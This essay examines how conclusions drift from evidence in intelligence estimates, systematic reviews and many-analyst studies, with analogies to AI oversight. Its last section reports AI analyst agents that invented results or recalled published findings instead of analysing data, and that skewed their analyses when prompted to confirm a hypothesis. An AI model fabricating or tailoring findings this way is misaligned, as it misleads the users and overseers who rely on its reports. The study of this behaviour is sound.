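The agencies' wording on biological weapons became much more certain over three years.

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents |
| December 2000 | One credible source "suggests" Iraq has produced agents, but the agencies "cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA analysts judge that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
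| September 2002 | The CIA's director tells senators "we know" Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | The estimate states with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

Curveball supplied most of the new evidence on the mobile laboratories. Three other sources contributed one report each. One of them, who had links to an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had warned about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report or attached the warning to it, and analysts were using the report again by July. An overseer who counted reports would have found just over 100, but they came from only four people, including the known fabricator.

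In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector "deemed credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the phrase to mean that he was reliable. The key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad had biological weapons. The Senate committee's 2004 inquiry concluded that this statement exaggerated what the agencies knew and left out the uncertainty.

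Writing key judgments involves condensing evidence, much like summarizing a subagent's notes for an orchestrator. The writer keeps the claim and drops details such as who made it, how many others support it, and what the test measured. Each cut may seem reasonable, but the reader can no longer tell a conclusion with several good sources from one that depends on a single unknown source. The President's daily briefing condensed the evidence further. The Commission found that the briefing's headlines left no room for doubt, and that repeated articles on one subject could look like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

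Summarizing an assessment can also remove weak evidence. The agencies mentioned the reports about uranium from Africa in the body of the estimate but left them out of the key judgments because they could not confirm that Iraq had obtained any.

### How assumptions became findings

The agencies had reason to expect Iraq to hide weapons. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than they had thought. Iraq then spent years obstructing inspectors.

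The Commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had hidden weapons, but this suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to demand proof that the weapons did not exist. When inspectors left in 1998, analysts assumed that Iraq had the opportunity and the desire to restart its nuclear programme, but by the end of 2000 they had seen no firm evidence that it was doing so. The tubes then appeared to confirm what analysts already expected.

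The Senate committee's 2004 report described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgments. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq kept a biological programme. If it did, the analyst is 80% sure that it moved production into trucks, and if it did that, 80% sure that the trucks are operating. The analyst should be only 51% sure that Iraq has trucks producing biological agents. An analyst who treats each step as a fact before taking the next will instead be 80% sure.

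The presumption also changed how analysts read contrary evidence. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. A CIA memorandum about the mobile laboratories stated that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

Good concealment can explain why a search failed, but each failure should still make analysts at least a little less sure that the laboratories exist. Suppose they start out 80% sure, and each independent search has a 30% chance of finding the laboratories if they are there. After five failed searches, the analysts should be about 40% sure. If Iraq hides the laboratories so well that each search has only a 5% chance, the failures are less informative, and the analysts should still be about 76% sure.

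### Findings by stage

The Commission's findings cover every stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Finding evidence | After 1998, the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons programmes |
| Vetting evidence | Defense HUMINT did not vet Curveball, and the CIA was slow to examine forged documents about uranium from Niger |
| Passing evidence on | A known fabricator's report stayed in use, and doubts about Curveball did not reach Powell |
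| Weighing evidence | Most agencies misread the tubes, and analysts dismissed contrary evidence as deception |
| Stating certainty | The agencies expressed "high confidence" in a judgment that depended mainly on one source |

The stages also affected one another. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons, but the officers collecting intelligence tended to dismiss these reports as disinformation. Collectors often worked from requests designed to support the prevailing view. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service also rewarded what managers could measure, which was largely the number of sources an officer recruited. This encouraged officers to recruit people who were easy to reach but knew little.

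Better checks on evidence gathering would have helped some judgments much more than others. The Niger documents were easy to identify as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday, and international inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they reviewed the papers. But the documents reached the US embassy in Rome only after the agencies had finished the estimate, and only the Energy Department had relied much on the Niger reports.

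Discrediting Curveball would have removed most of the evidence for mobile laboratories. The official who called the December meeting thought this would leave one other human source, "but not much more". The judgment might still have stood, because the agencies already believed in 1999 that Iraq was probably working on biological weapons, but they would have had far less reason to change "probably" to "has".

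The Commission mainly blamed analysis for the error about the tubes, because the important facts were already known or easy to obtain. Checking the estimate's statements against their sources would have corrected some mistakes, such as a claim that workers at a magnet plant had come from Iraq's old centrifuge programme. But it would not have revealed that the tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges.

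The Iraq case shows that good checks on evidence gathering would have left one of the estimate's most important errors in place, but it isn't an example of sound gathering followed by failed synthesis.

### The 2017 assessment of Russian interference

In December 2016, President Obama asked the intelligence agencies to report what they knew about Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) produced an assessment and released a declassified version on 6 January 2017. Their most disputed judgment was that President Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

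Investigators could not settle what Putin had wanted with a search like the one in Iraq. They could judge only whether the evidence and the process justified the conclusion, and three groups did.

- The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* appeared in April 2020. The committee reviewed the intelligence reports behind the assessment and interviewed the people who had written and overseen it. It relied on the agencies' word that they had accurately reported the most sensitive information.
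- CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is a memo by the agency's own analysts, ordered by John Ratcliffe, the CIA director. They used CIA records and examined the raw intelligence behind the most important report.
- Republican staff wrote the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025) on the orders of the committee's chairman at the time, Devin Nunes. It dates from September 2020, but the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified it only in July 2025. In its *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), the committee stated that the staff had reviewed every raw report that the agencies identified as a source for the judgments.

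| Issue | Senate committee | CIA reviewers | House majority staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Putin favoured Trump | Public statements, Russian state media and specific intelligence support it | One credible but ambiguous secret report, plus a plausible inference | One "unverifiable" fragment is the only classified support for "aspired" |
| Confidence | Both levels were reasonable | Moderate was justified, high was not | The judgment broke several analytic standards |
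| Other explanations | The deadline contributed to the lack of a formal analysis of competing hypotheses | The authors left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent | The authors ignored strong signs pointing another way |
| Process | Open debate and no political pressure | Too rushed and too closed, with too much involvement by agency heads | Rushed, under "unusual directives" from Obama and CIA director John Brennan |

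The Senate committee found the assessment sound as a whole but criticised its thin treatment of earlier elections and its outdated material on Russian media. The CIA reviewers called it "defensible" overall and praised much of its sourcing.

Accounts of the House report quote its objections to the judgment about Putin's preference. *House Investigators* (2025), from the conservative magazine The Federalist, quotes the passages about the fragment and the contrary signs. Pentchoukov (2025) reports that the committee's main complaint was about three "substandard" intelligence reports. The description of the process comes from the Washington Examiner.

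### Disagreements over the same evidence

The CIA and House reviewers disagreed about the same short clause. A senior CIA officer told the agency's reviewers that "five people read it five ways". The CIA reviewers compared the secret report with the raw intelligence and found that it represented the clause accurately. They also found that the authors' interpretation fitted the raw intelligence best, although the assessment should have been clearer about how the source had obtained the information. The House staff considered the clause too short and unclear to support the judgment. Comparing the clause with its source could not settle how much weight it deserved.

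The confidence level was easier to check. The agencies had explained in an annex that high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources. The assessment as a whole cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, but the CIA reviewers found that it emphasised only one secret report in support of the "aspired" judgment. An overseer could make a similar count without being an expert on Russia. Such a count would also have raised doubts about the "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. But the result depends on what qualifies as evidence. The Senate committee included public statements and state media, while the CIA reviewers treated the rest of the case as an inference from public behaviour and logic.

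The first draft had made the problem harder to see by combining Putin's supposed wish to help Trump with two better-supported aims, undermining faith in American democracy and damaging Hillary Clinton. NSA officials and a few others objected to high confidence in the claim about Trump, so the authors made it a separate judgment. According to the CIA reviewers, it then "struggled to stand on its own". An overseer should therefore check the evidence for each claim in a conclusion separately.

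A third disagreement was over the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. The FBI insisted on including it, and the agencies put a two-page summary in an annex, stating that they had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted this, since everyone it interviewed said the same. The CIA reviewers pointed out that the main text referred to the annex in a list of support for the "aspired" judgment, which made the allegations look like evidence. Both accounts could be correct, because readers may give weight to material the analysts ignored.

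The investigators also got different impressions of the process. Witnesses told the Senate committee that they had debated freely, and the committee heard no significant objections. The CIA reviewers quoted emails written at the time. In one, the director of the NSA told Brennan that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had to review the intelligence. In another, the two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia argued that the judgment was weakly supported and unnecessary, and should be removed. The drafters nevertheless told the CIA reviewers that nobody had pressured them to reach a particular conclusion.

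The CIA authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to discuss the draft formally with other agencies. The CIA reviewers thought the short deadlines had probably led people to focus on "precision of language and sourcing" instead of larger changes to the argument. People overseeing a model may well do the same when they are short of time.

Political disputes surrounded both releases in 2025. In ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), Gabbard's office accused the Obama administration of manufacturing the assessment. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called her accusation of a treasonous conspiracy baseless. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) accused Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history. The reviewers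 differed in politics, method and access to evidence, so their disagreement doesn't show how much neutral auditors would disagree.

### Mechanisms and failure rates

Inquiries are good at revealing how a particular error happened. The Commission could trace Curveball's claims from the first interview to Powell's speech because it had the documents and could question the people involved. It found that the division chief didn't know how important his warning was, which a benchmark score would not have revealed.

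Official inquiries can't show how often such errors happen, because governments rarely investigate estimates that turned out well. Suppose agencies write 1,000 estimates, 40 are wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones depend on a single source. If 180 of the correct estimates also depend on a single source, the error rate is 10% for single-source estimates and 2.5% for the rest. If 480 of the correct estimates do, the error rate is 4% for both groups. In either case, an inquiry that examined only the 40 failures would find that half of them depended on a single source.

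Hindsight is another difficulty, as the Commission acknowledged, noting that other major intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had weapons. After 2003, investigators knew that the wall in the satellite images mattered, but analysts in 2001 had to pick it out from many other inconsistencies, most of which may have had innocent explanations. A rule against going beyond the evidence might have prevented the errors of 2002, but in 1990 analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme because they relied on what they had been able to detect. To judge such a rule, someone would have to compare a large set of conclusions, both sound and unsound, with the evidence for them.

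## Surveys of published systematic reviews

Medical researchers have compared the conclusions of hundreds of systematic reviews with the reviews' own results. A published review contains both, so a reader can check whether the conclusion fits the results without repeating the search. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the synthesis, regardless of how well the evidence was gathered.

### How a team makes a review

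The team first writes a protocol that sets the question and the rules for which studies qualify. It searches databases, screens titles and abstracts, and reads the remaining studies in full. It then extracts the numbers and judges each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in the study distorted its result. If the studies are similar enough, a statistician combines them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. The team rates its certainty in the combined evidence, often with a system called GRADE, whose users don't always agree. Finally, it writes the discussion, the conclusion and the abstract.

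Two people normally share the early steps of a systematic review. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) recommends that at least two reviewers screen titles and abstracts independently, and that two take part in choosing among the full texts and in judging risk of bias. A second person should repeat the data extraction or check it rigorously, because the first may miscopy or overlook a number.

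Whiting and colleagues make no such recommendation for the conclusion. Co-authors and peer reviewers read it, but they start from a draft that already states what the evidence means. The time required doesn't explain the difference, since two people may spend weeks screening thousands of abstracts, whereas a second author could read the finished results and write a rival conclusion in an afternoon.

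A meta-analysis makes part of a review's synthesis checkable, which is an advantage over most research pipelines. For drug X, a second statistician using the same formula would get the same combined result. But the review team must still decide whether the trials belong together and what to tell doctors about such an uncertain result.

### What the checklists cover

People who oversee reviews have three widely used instruments. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has 16 questions for judging how well a team conducted its review. ROBIS has 24 questions for judging whether a review is biased. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that authors should report, or 42 if each sub-item counts separately.

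The table below sorts every item by the work an assessor must examine to answer it. An item counts as interpretation if it concerns the authors' conclusions from their results or belongs to the instrument's section on those conclusions.

| Stage | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS | PRISMA 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (question, eligibility rules, protocol) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gathering (search, selection, extraction, appraisal of each study) | 7 | 10 | 12 |
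| Combining results (meta-analysis, variation between studies, missing results, certainty) | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Interpretation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other (title, abstract, funding, conflicts of interest, data sharing) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 42 |

Only 8 of the 82 items reach the interpretation:

- AMSTAR 2, item 13: whether the authors took the studies' risk of bias into account when interpreting the results.
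- ROBIS, question A: whether the interpretation addressed every concern the assessor found at earlier stages.
- ROBIS, question B: whether the authors considered how relevant the studies were to their question.
- ROBIS, question C: whether they avoided emphasising results because they were statistically significant.
- PRISMA 2020, items 23a to 23d: a general interpretation, the limitations of the evidence, the limitations of the review process, and the implications for practice, policy and research.

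A looser rule would add AMSTAR 2 items 14 and 15, which cover the discussion of variation between studies and of publication bias (the tendency of journals and authors to publish favourable results). PRISMA 2020 also has a separate 12-item checklist for abstracts, including two items on limitations and interpretation.

A small number of items can still have a large influence. Shea and colleagues list item 13 among seven critical items. Under their suggested scheme, a review that fails any one of the seven gets a "low" confidence rating at best, even if its search was perfect.

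The bigger weakness is that a review can pass these items with a wrong interpretation. Authors satisfy item 23a of PRISMA 2020 by providing an interpretation, whether or not it is right, and Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge how well a team conducted its review. A review of three well-run trials could pass item 13 of AMSTAR 2 and still recommend drug X to everyone over 50. ROBIS gives conclusions the most weight, since a review that includes only badly biased studies can still get a good rating if its conclusions allow for the bias. But none of the eight items requires assessors to draw their own conclusions from the results.

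Assessors can also skip these items. *Medication adherence influencing factors*, an overview of reviews about why patients do or don't take their medicines, used ROBIS without its three questions on interpretation. The assessors had not extracted any data from the reviews' discussion sections, so they based their overall judgment on the earlier stages alone.

When assessors do look at the later stages, they may agree less. In *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) had three people rate 31 reviews of complementary medicine and measured their agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On AMSTAR 2, the coefficient was 0.97 for whether the review listed and justified its excluded studies, 0.52 for item 13, and 0.19 for whether the review authors satisfactorily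 explained the variation between studies. On ROBIS, it was 0.55 for data collection and 0.17 for synthesis.

An early test of ROBIS by Whiting and colleagues supports this. Two assessors disagreed about the synthesis in five of eight reviews, more than for any other part. However, Shea and colleagues tested AMSTAR 2 with three pairs of raters and 54 reviews, and found about as much agreement on item 13 as on the other items. Synthesis as a whole seems harder to rate consistently than gathering, but the evidence about interpretation in particular is mixed.

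### Types of spin

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, whether or not the authors intend it. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, searched the literature for ways reviews mislead and discussed the list until they agreed on it. They identified 39 types of spin, 28 of which can occur in the main text and 21 in the abstract.

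| Category | Types in main text | Types in abstract | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | 10 | 8 | Reporting only the outcomes that favour the treatment |
| Misleading interpretation | 13 | 10 | Claiming a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the studies |
| Inappropriate extrapolation | 5 | 3 | Recommending one drug when the review covered a whole class |

All four forms of synthesis error appear in the list. Selective reporting is omission, and ignoring the risk of bias is wrong weighting. Extrapolating to patients or drugs outside the review comes close to invention.

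One of their examples shows overstated certainty. A review compared albumin, a blood protein given as a fluid, with simpler salt solutions in seriously ill patients. The review concluded that "albumin is a safe treatment". In its pooled result, patients who received albumin were 11% more likely to die, with a confidence interval from 5% less likely to 28% more likely. For patients with burns, the estimated increase was 76%, with an interval from a 9% decrease to a 178% increase. These results were not statistically significant, but they did not come close to showing that albumin was safe. A reader could see the problem from the review alone, even if every number in it matched its source.

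Yavchitz and colleagues also asked editors and methodologists at Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which types of spin in an abstract were most likely to mislead. The 122 respondents, about a quarter of those invited, gave the highest rating to recommendations for clinical practice that the findings don't support, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting. They rated descriptions of spin, so the survey didn't measure how spin affects readers.

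A trial described by Mahtani (2016), in *'Spin' in reports of clinical research*, measured how spin affects readers. Half of 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer studies containing spin, and the other half read the same abstracts without it. Those who read the abstracts with spin were slightly more likely to consider the treatments beneficial, but they also rated the studies as less rigorous, so some readers may notice spin and still be influenced by it.

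Authors may get a conclusion wrong even without a motive to do so. Yavchitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which hospital practitioners and final-year medical students were asked to choose the appropriate conclusion for the abstracts of four Cochrane reviews. Most participants could not identify the right direction of effect and strength of evidence, although someone else had already gathered and combined the evidence.

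### How often reviews contain spin

Nascimento, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Eight in Every 10 Abstracts of Low Back Pain Systematic Reviews*, examined 66 reviews of physical therapy published between 2015 and 2017. They defined spin as an overstated interpretation of the results and looked for the seven types that the Cochrane respondents had ranked most severe. They found at least one of these types in 80% of the abstracts.

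The rate of spin depended heavily on the publisher. *A reminder to guide practice using information from the full-text (not abstract)*, a summary by the physiotherapy database PEDro, reports that seven of the nine Cochrane abstracts were free of spin, compared with six of the 57 others. An earlier conference version by Port Nascimento, Moseley and colleagues, *Can we trust what we read on reviews abstracts of interventions*, included 56 non-Cochrane reviews and reported the same overall rate. Two people coded the abstracts independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The published kappa values measure agreement beyond chance between each abstract and its own full text, not between the two coders.

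The 80% rate can include abstracts whose conclusions were correct. The most common fault, in 73% of abstracts, was selective reporting of harms. The coders could count missing information as spin, so many of these abstracts may simply have left harms out. None had a title claiming a benefit that the findings didn't support.

The gap between Cochrane and other publishers might reflect better evidence gathering, since the Cochrane reviews also scored higher on AMSTAR 2. But PEDro reports that other journals had republished four of the nine Cochrane reviews, and the republished versions had more spin in their abstracts. The teams had presumably gathered the same evidence for both versions, so the writing or editing must have made the difference. Four reviews are too few to say how large that difference usually is. The republished versions also got lower AMSTAR 2 ratings, which suggests that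 those ratings depend partly on how much of their methods the authors describe.

A larger survey, *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* (2025), covered 200 reviews with meta-analyses published between 2020 and 2022. It defined spin as reporting that highlighted a greater benefit than the results showed. Two reviewers, extracting data independently, found spin in the main text of 154 reviews (77.0%) and in the abstracts of 151. The most common category was misleading interpretation, which appeared in about 86% of the main texts with spin.

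Surveys in other fields found less spin. Mahtani cites one on psychological therapies. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* examined leading journals of hand, elbow and shoulder surgery, and *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* examined treatments for nerve damage caused by diabetes.

| Subject | Reviews | Where coders looked | Reviews with spin |
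|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 66 | Abstract, seven types | 80% |
| Rehabilitation | 200 | Main text | 77% |
| Hand, elbow and shoulder surgery | 54 | Abstract | 52% |
| Psychological therapies | 95 | Any spin in the review | 28% |
| Diabetic neuropathy | 114 | Abstract, nine types | 8% |

Differences this large probably reflect the rules for coding spin as well as how the reviews' authors write. The diabetes survey looked for nine severe types of spin and found it in 9 of 114 abstracts, while the back pain survey looked for seven types and found it in most of its abstracts.

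*Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* reports close to perfect agreement between coders on one team (kappa 0.94) for a narrower task. But those coders had practised together on a pilot set, and the paper acknowledges that judging spin is not completely objective. Their agreement doesn't show that a separately trained team would have flagged the same abstracts.

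These surveys are good evidence that authors often describe their results too favourably, even when they have gathered the studies carefully. They do not give the synthesis error rate needed for the earlier arithmetic, because a review counts as containing spin if it has even one mild phrase of it, but not if it wrongly combines incompatible trials and describes the result faithfully.

Comparing the conclusions of different reviews provides even weaker evidence. Mahtani describes an analysis of reviews on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Five of the six reviews with financial ties to the food industry reported no association, whereas 10 of the 12 with no declared conflict found that the drinks could be a risk factor. Reviewers with industry ties may have weighed the evidence differently, but they may also have chosen different studies.

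### Does PRISMA 2020 reduce spin?

In the rehabilitation survey, reviews that used the PRISMA 2020 checklist were less likely to contain spin. The odds ratio was 0.27 for the main text (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.57) and 0.39 for the abstract. The odds of spin are the probability that a review contains it divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 88% of the reviews that didn't use the checklist contained spin in the main text, an odds ratio of 0.27 would mean that about 66% of those that used it did. That would be a large difference, but the checklist may not have caused it.

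Careful teams may be more likely both to use the PRISMA 2020 checklist and to write conclusions without spin. In the invented figures below, 60% of careful teams' reviews and 95% of careless teams' reviews contain spin, whether or not the team used the checklist.

| | Used PRISMA 2020 | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful teams | 48 of 80 reviews have spin | 12 of 20 |
| Careless teams | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 |
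| All teams | 67 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

The odds ratio here is 0.28, and 155 of the 200 reviews contain spin. Both figures are close to the survey's, even though the checklist has no effect.

Other differences could produce the same pattern. Page and colleagues published PRISMA 2020 in March 2021, so many of the reviews that didn't use it appeared too early to do so. Journals that require the checklist may also have stricter editors or allow longer abstracts. Port Nascimento and colleagues found that better-reported abstracts were longer as well as having less spin, and a 500-word abstract has more room for harms and confidence intervals than a 200-word one.

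The checklist might still help. An author who has to discuss the limitations of the evidence may find it awkward to ignore them later in the paper, and some types of spin are failures to report items on the checklist. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning authors or journals to use it. Page and colleagues note that researchers had tested only 11 of 31 proposed ways of getting authors to follow reporting guidelines, mostly in observational studies with the same weakness.

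### Reverse spin

Authors can also draw conclusions that are less favourable than their results. Yavchitz and colleagues deliberately left this out of their definition of spin, partly because earlier studies had done so. Surveys that use the definition therefore look only for conclusions that are too favourable.

In *Reverse spin bias*, O'Leary, La Rosa and Polosa (2026) named the opposite error. They noticed it in reviews of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, then found it in reviews of medical cannabis for pain. From 20 reviews, they catalogued five ways in which authors set aside a benefit they had found: discounting the evidence base, discrediting the primary studies, appealing to fear, dismissing the treatment in advance, and omitting findings.

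The trade magazine Asian Trader reported one survey's figures for e-cigarettes. Of 16 reviews published between 2021 and 2025, 13 found that e-cigarettes helped significantly more people quit smoking than alternatives such as nicotine patches or a placebo. Three of those 13 reviews recommended e-cigarettes, five advised against them, and five made no recommendation.

These figures don't show how common reverse spin is in medicine. O'Leary and colleagues chose two controversial treatments after noticing the pattern in one of them, and the British charity Drug Science says they aimed to illustrate the bias. The team's research centre in Catania also exists to promote harm reduction, which favours e-cigarettes for smokers who would otherwise keep smoking.

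Such a refusal is not always an error. A review may show that e-cigarettes help people quit smoking within six months but contain little evidence about the effects of using them for 20 years. Authors who decline to recommend them for that reason are weighing long-term effects, which the pooled result doesn't measure. They would be at fault if they hid the benefit, or if they rejected trials as too weak when they would have accepted similar trials of another treatment. An assessor who compares only the recommendation with the main result can't tell these cases apart, and needs to see the authors' reasons.

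### Cochrane's review of masks

The most public dispute over a review's conclusion involved Cochrane. In January 2023, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, which covered 78 randomised trials of masks, hand washing and other measures. The review compared medical or surgical masks with no masks, mostly in the community.

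| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Relative risk with masks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness resembling flu or Covid | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.09 |
| Flu or Covid confirmed by a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 | 0.72 to 1.42 |

A relative risk of 0.95 means 5% fewer illnesses among people assigned to masks. The interval runs from 16% fewer to 9% more. For confirmed infections, it runs from 28% fewer to 42% more.

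The authors rated the evidence for both outcomes as moderately certain and wrote that masks "probably" make little or no difference. In their conclusions, they wrote more cautiously that the effects of masks were uncertain and that bias in the trials and poor adherence made it hard to draw firm conclusions. A reader could quote either passage accurately, and each would give a different impression of the review. The first passage is also hard to reconcile with the interval for confirmed infections, which includes a reduction of more than a quarter.

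Tom Jefferson, the lead author, went further in an interview with the journalist Maryanne Demasi that February. "There is just no evidence that they make any difference," he said of masks. Bret Stephens quoted him in a New York Times column, *The Mask Mandates Did Nothing* (2023), and many commentators took the review to show that masks don't work.

On 10 March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, that the results were inconclusive, and that it could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk. She apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary and said Cochrane was discussing changes with the authors.

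Her distinction matters because many people in the trials didn't wear the masks. In the largest trial, in villages in Bangladesh, a campaign raised proper mask wearing from 13% to 42%. If a mask reduced its wearer's risk by a fifth and protected nobody else, the campaign would reduce infections across a village by only about 6%. A pooled estimate of 5% fewer illnesses is therefore compatible both with masks that modestly protect their wearers and with masks that do nothing.

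Jefferson objected that the apology came from Soares-Weiser, not the authors, and that the authors decide what their review says. The authors also have a substantive case. A government that recommends masks can't ensure that people wear them properly, so the effect of a recommendation under ordinary conditions may be what it needs to know. The pooled trials did not show a clear reduction, and the authors reported this. Cochrane's editors had also approved the text, including the summary for which Soares-Weiser later apologised.

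She did not dispute the numbers in the table, so extracting them again would not have resolved the argument. Surveys of spin would probably have missed the problem too. Yavchitz and colleagues list the mistake of treating an inconclusive result as proof of no effect, but their definition covers only statements that favour the treatment. O'Leary and colleagues' definition applies only when authors dismiss a statistically significant benefit, and the mask trials had not found one.

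## Experiments in which analysts receive the same data

Soares-Weiser and Jefferson disagreed about the mask trials although both accepted the same table of results. A many-analyst study creates that situation on purpose by having independent analysts answer one question from the same data. The organisers then compare the answers. Because the analysts are given the data, their differences must come from their decisions about which records to use, how to measure each quantity, which statistical model to fit and what the results mean.

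An organiser might give the three trials of drug X to twenty statisticians. Some would pool all the patients. Others might leave out trial C because a fifth of its patients stopped taking the drug, and would then report that the drug nearly halves strokes. An overseer who compared their figures with the papers would find no mistakes in either group's work.

### Human teams

In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026).

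Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams for *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022) to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All the teams received the same survey answers, from 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016, along with figures on immigration. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to get published.

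The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models that produced estimates. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, found support for it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

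The organisers also checked every team's code. Some teams had made coding mistakes, and a few changed their results after hearing about them. The disagreement described above remained after those corrections.

To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made and surveyed the researchers about their expertise and beliefs. These factors together left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. The teams also drew different conclusions from similar results. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

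Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They could choose between two measures of immigration and among six policies, and immigration might well reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Some of the spread in results would then consist of correct answers to different questions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, and had never aimed to find the best test. People who commission research often ask equally loose questions, so an overseer should probably expect this kind of disagreement, even if better wording could prevent some of it.

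*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a better idea of how often conclusions change than a study of a single question can, because it covers a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced the same result as the original within a set tolerance, but in 74% the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. In another 24% the analyst found no effect or the result was inconclusive, and in 2% the analyst found the opposite effect.

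### AI analysts with assigned attitudes

Human many-analyst studies take months or years to organise, and nobody can assign a researcher's beliefs at random. AI agents remove both obstacles. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on three datasets:

- the red-card data from 2018
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
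- American election surveys, used to test whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their views on policy.

Each AI analyst received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, which removed much of the ambiguity that Engzell criticised. It then cleaned the data, chose its variables and model, and stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues used five prompts, which they call personas, to vary the analyst's attitude.

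A separate Claude model audited every run by reading its whole transcript, including the code and its output. The audit was needed because some agents in early trials had invented their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings without analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
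| Standard | No stated attitude | 23% |
| Positive | Be convinced in advance that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support and keep quiet about the instruction | 57% |

Even the runs that passed disagreed widely, with estimates on the election surveys ranging from negative to positive. Changing the persona from the negative one to the strong confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 points on the programming trial.

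Most of that increase came from telling the analyst to search for support. The negative and positive personas differed only modestly. The strong confirmation-seeking prompt told the analyst that its primary objective was to maximise the evidence and that the user didn't care how it did so. The 34 to 66 points therefore measure how far a determined user can push an AI analyst. An ordinary user who only hopes for a particular result is likely to have a much smaller effect.

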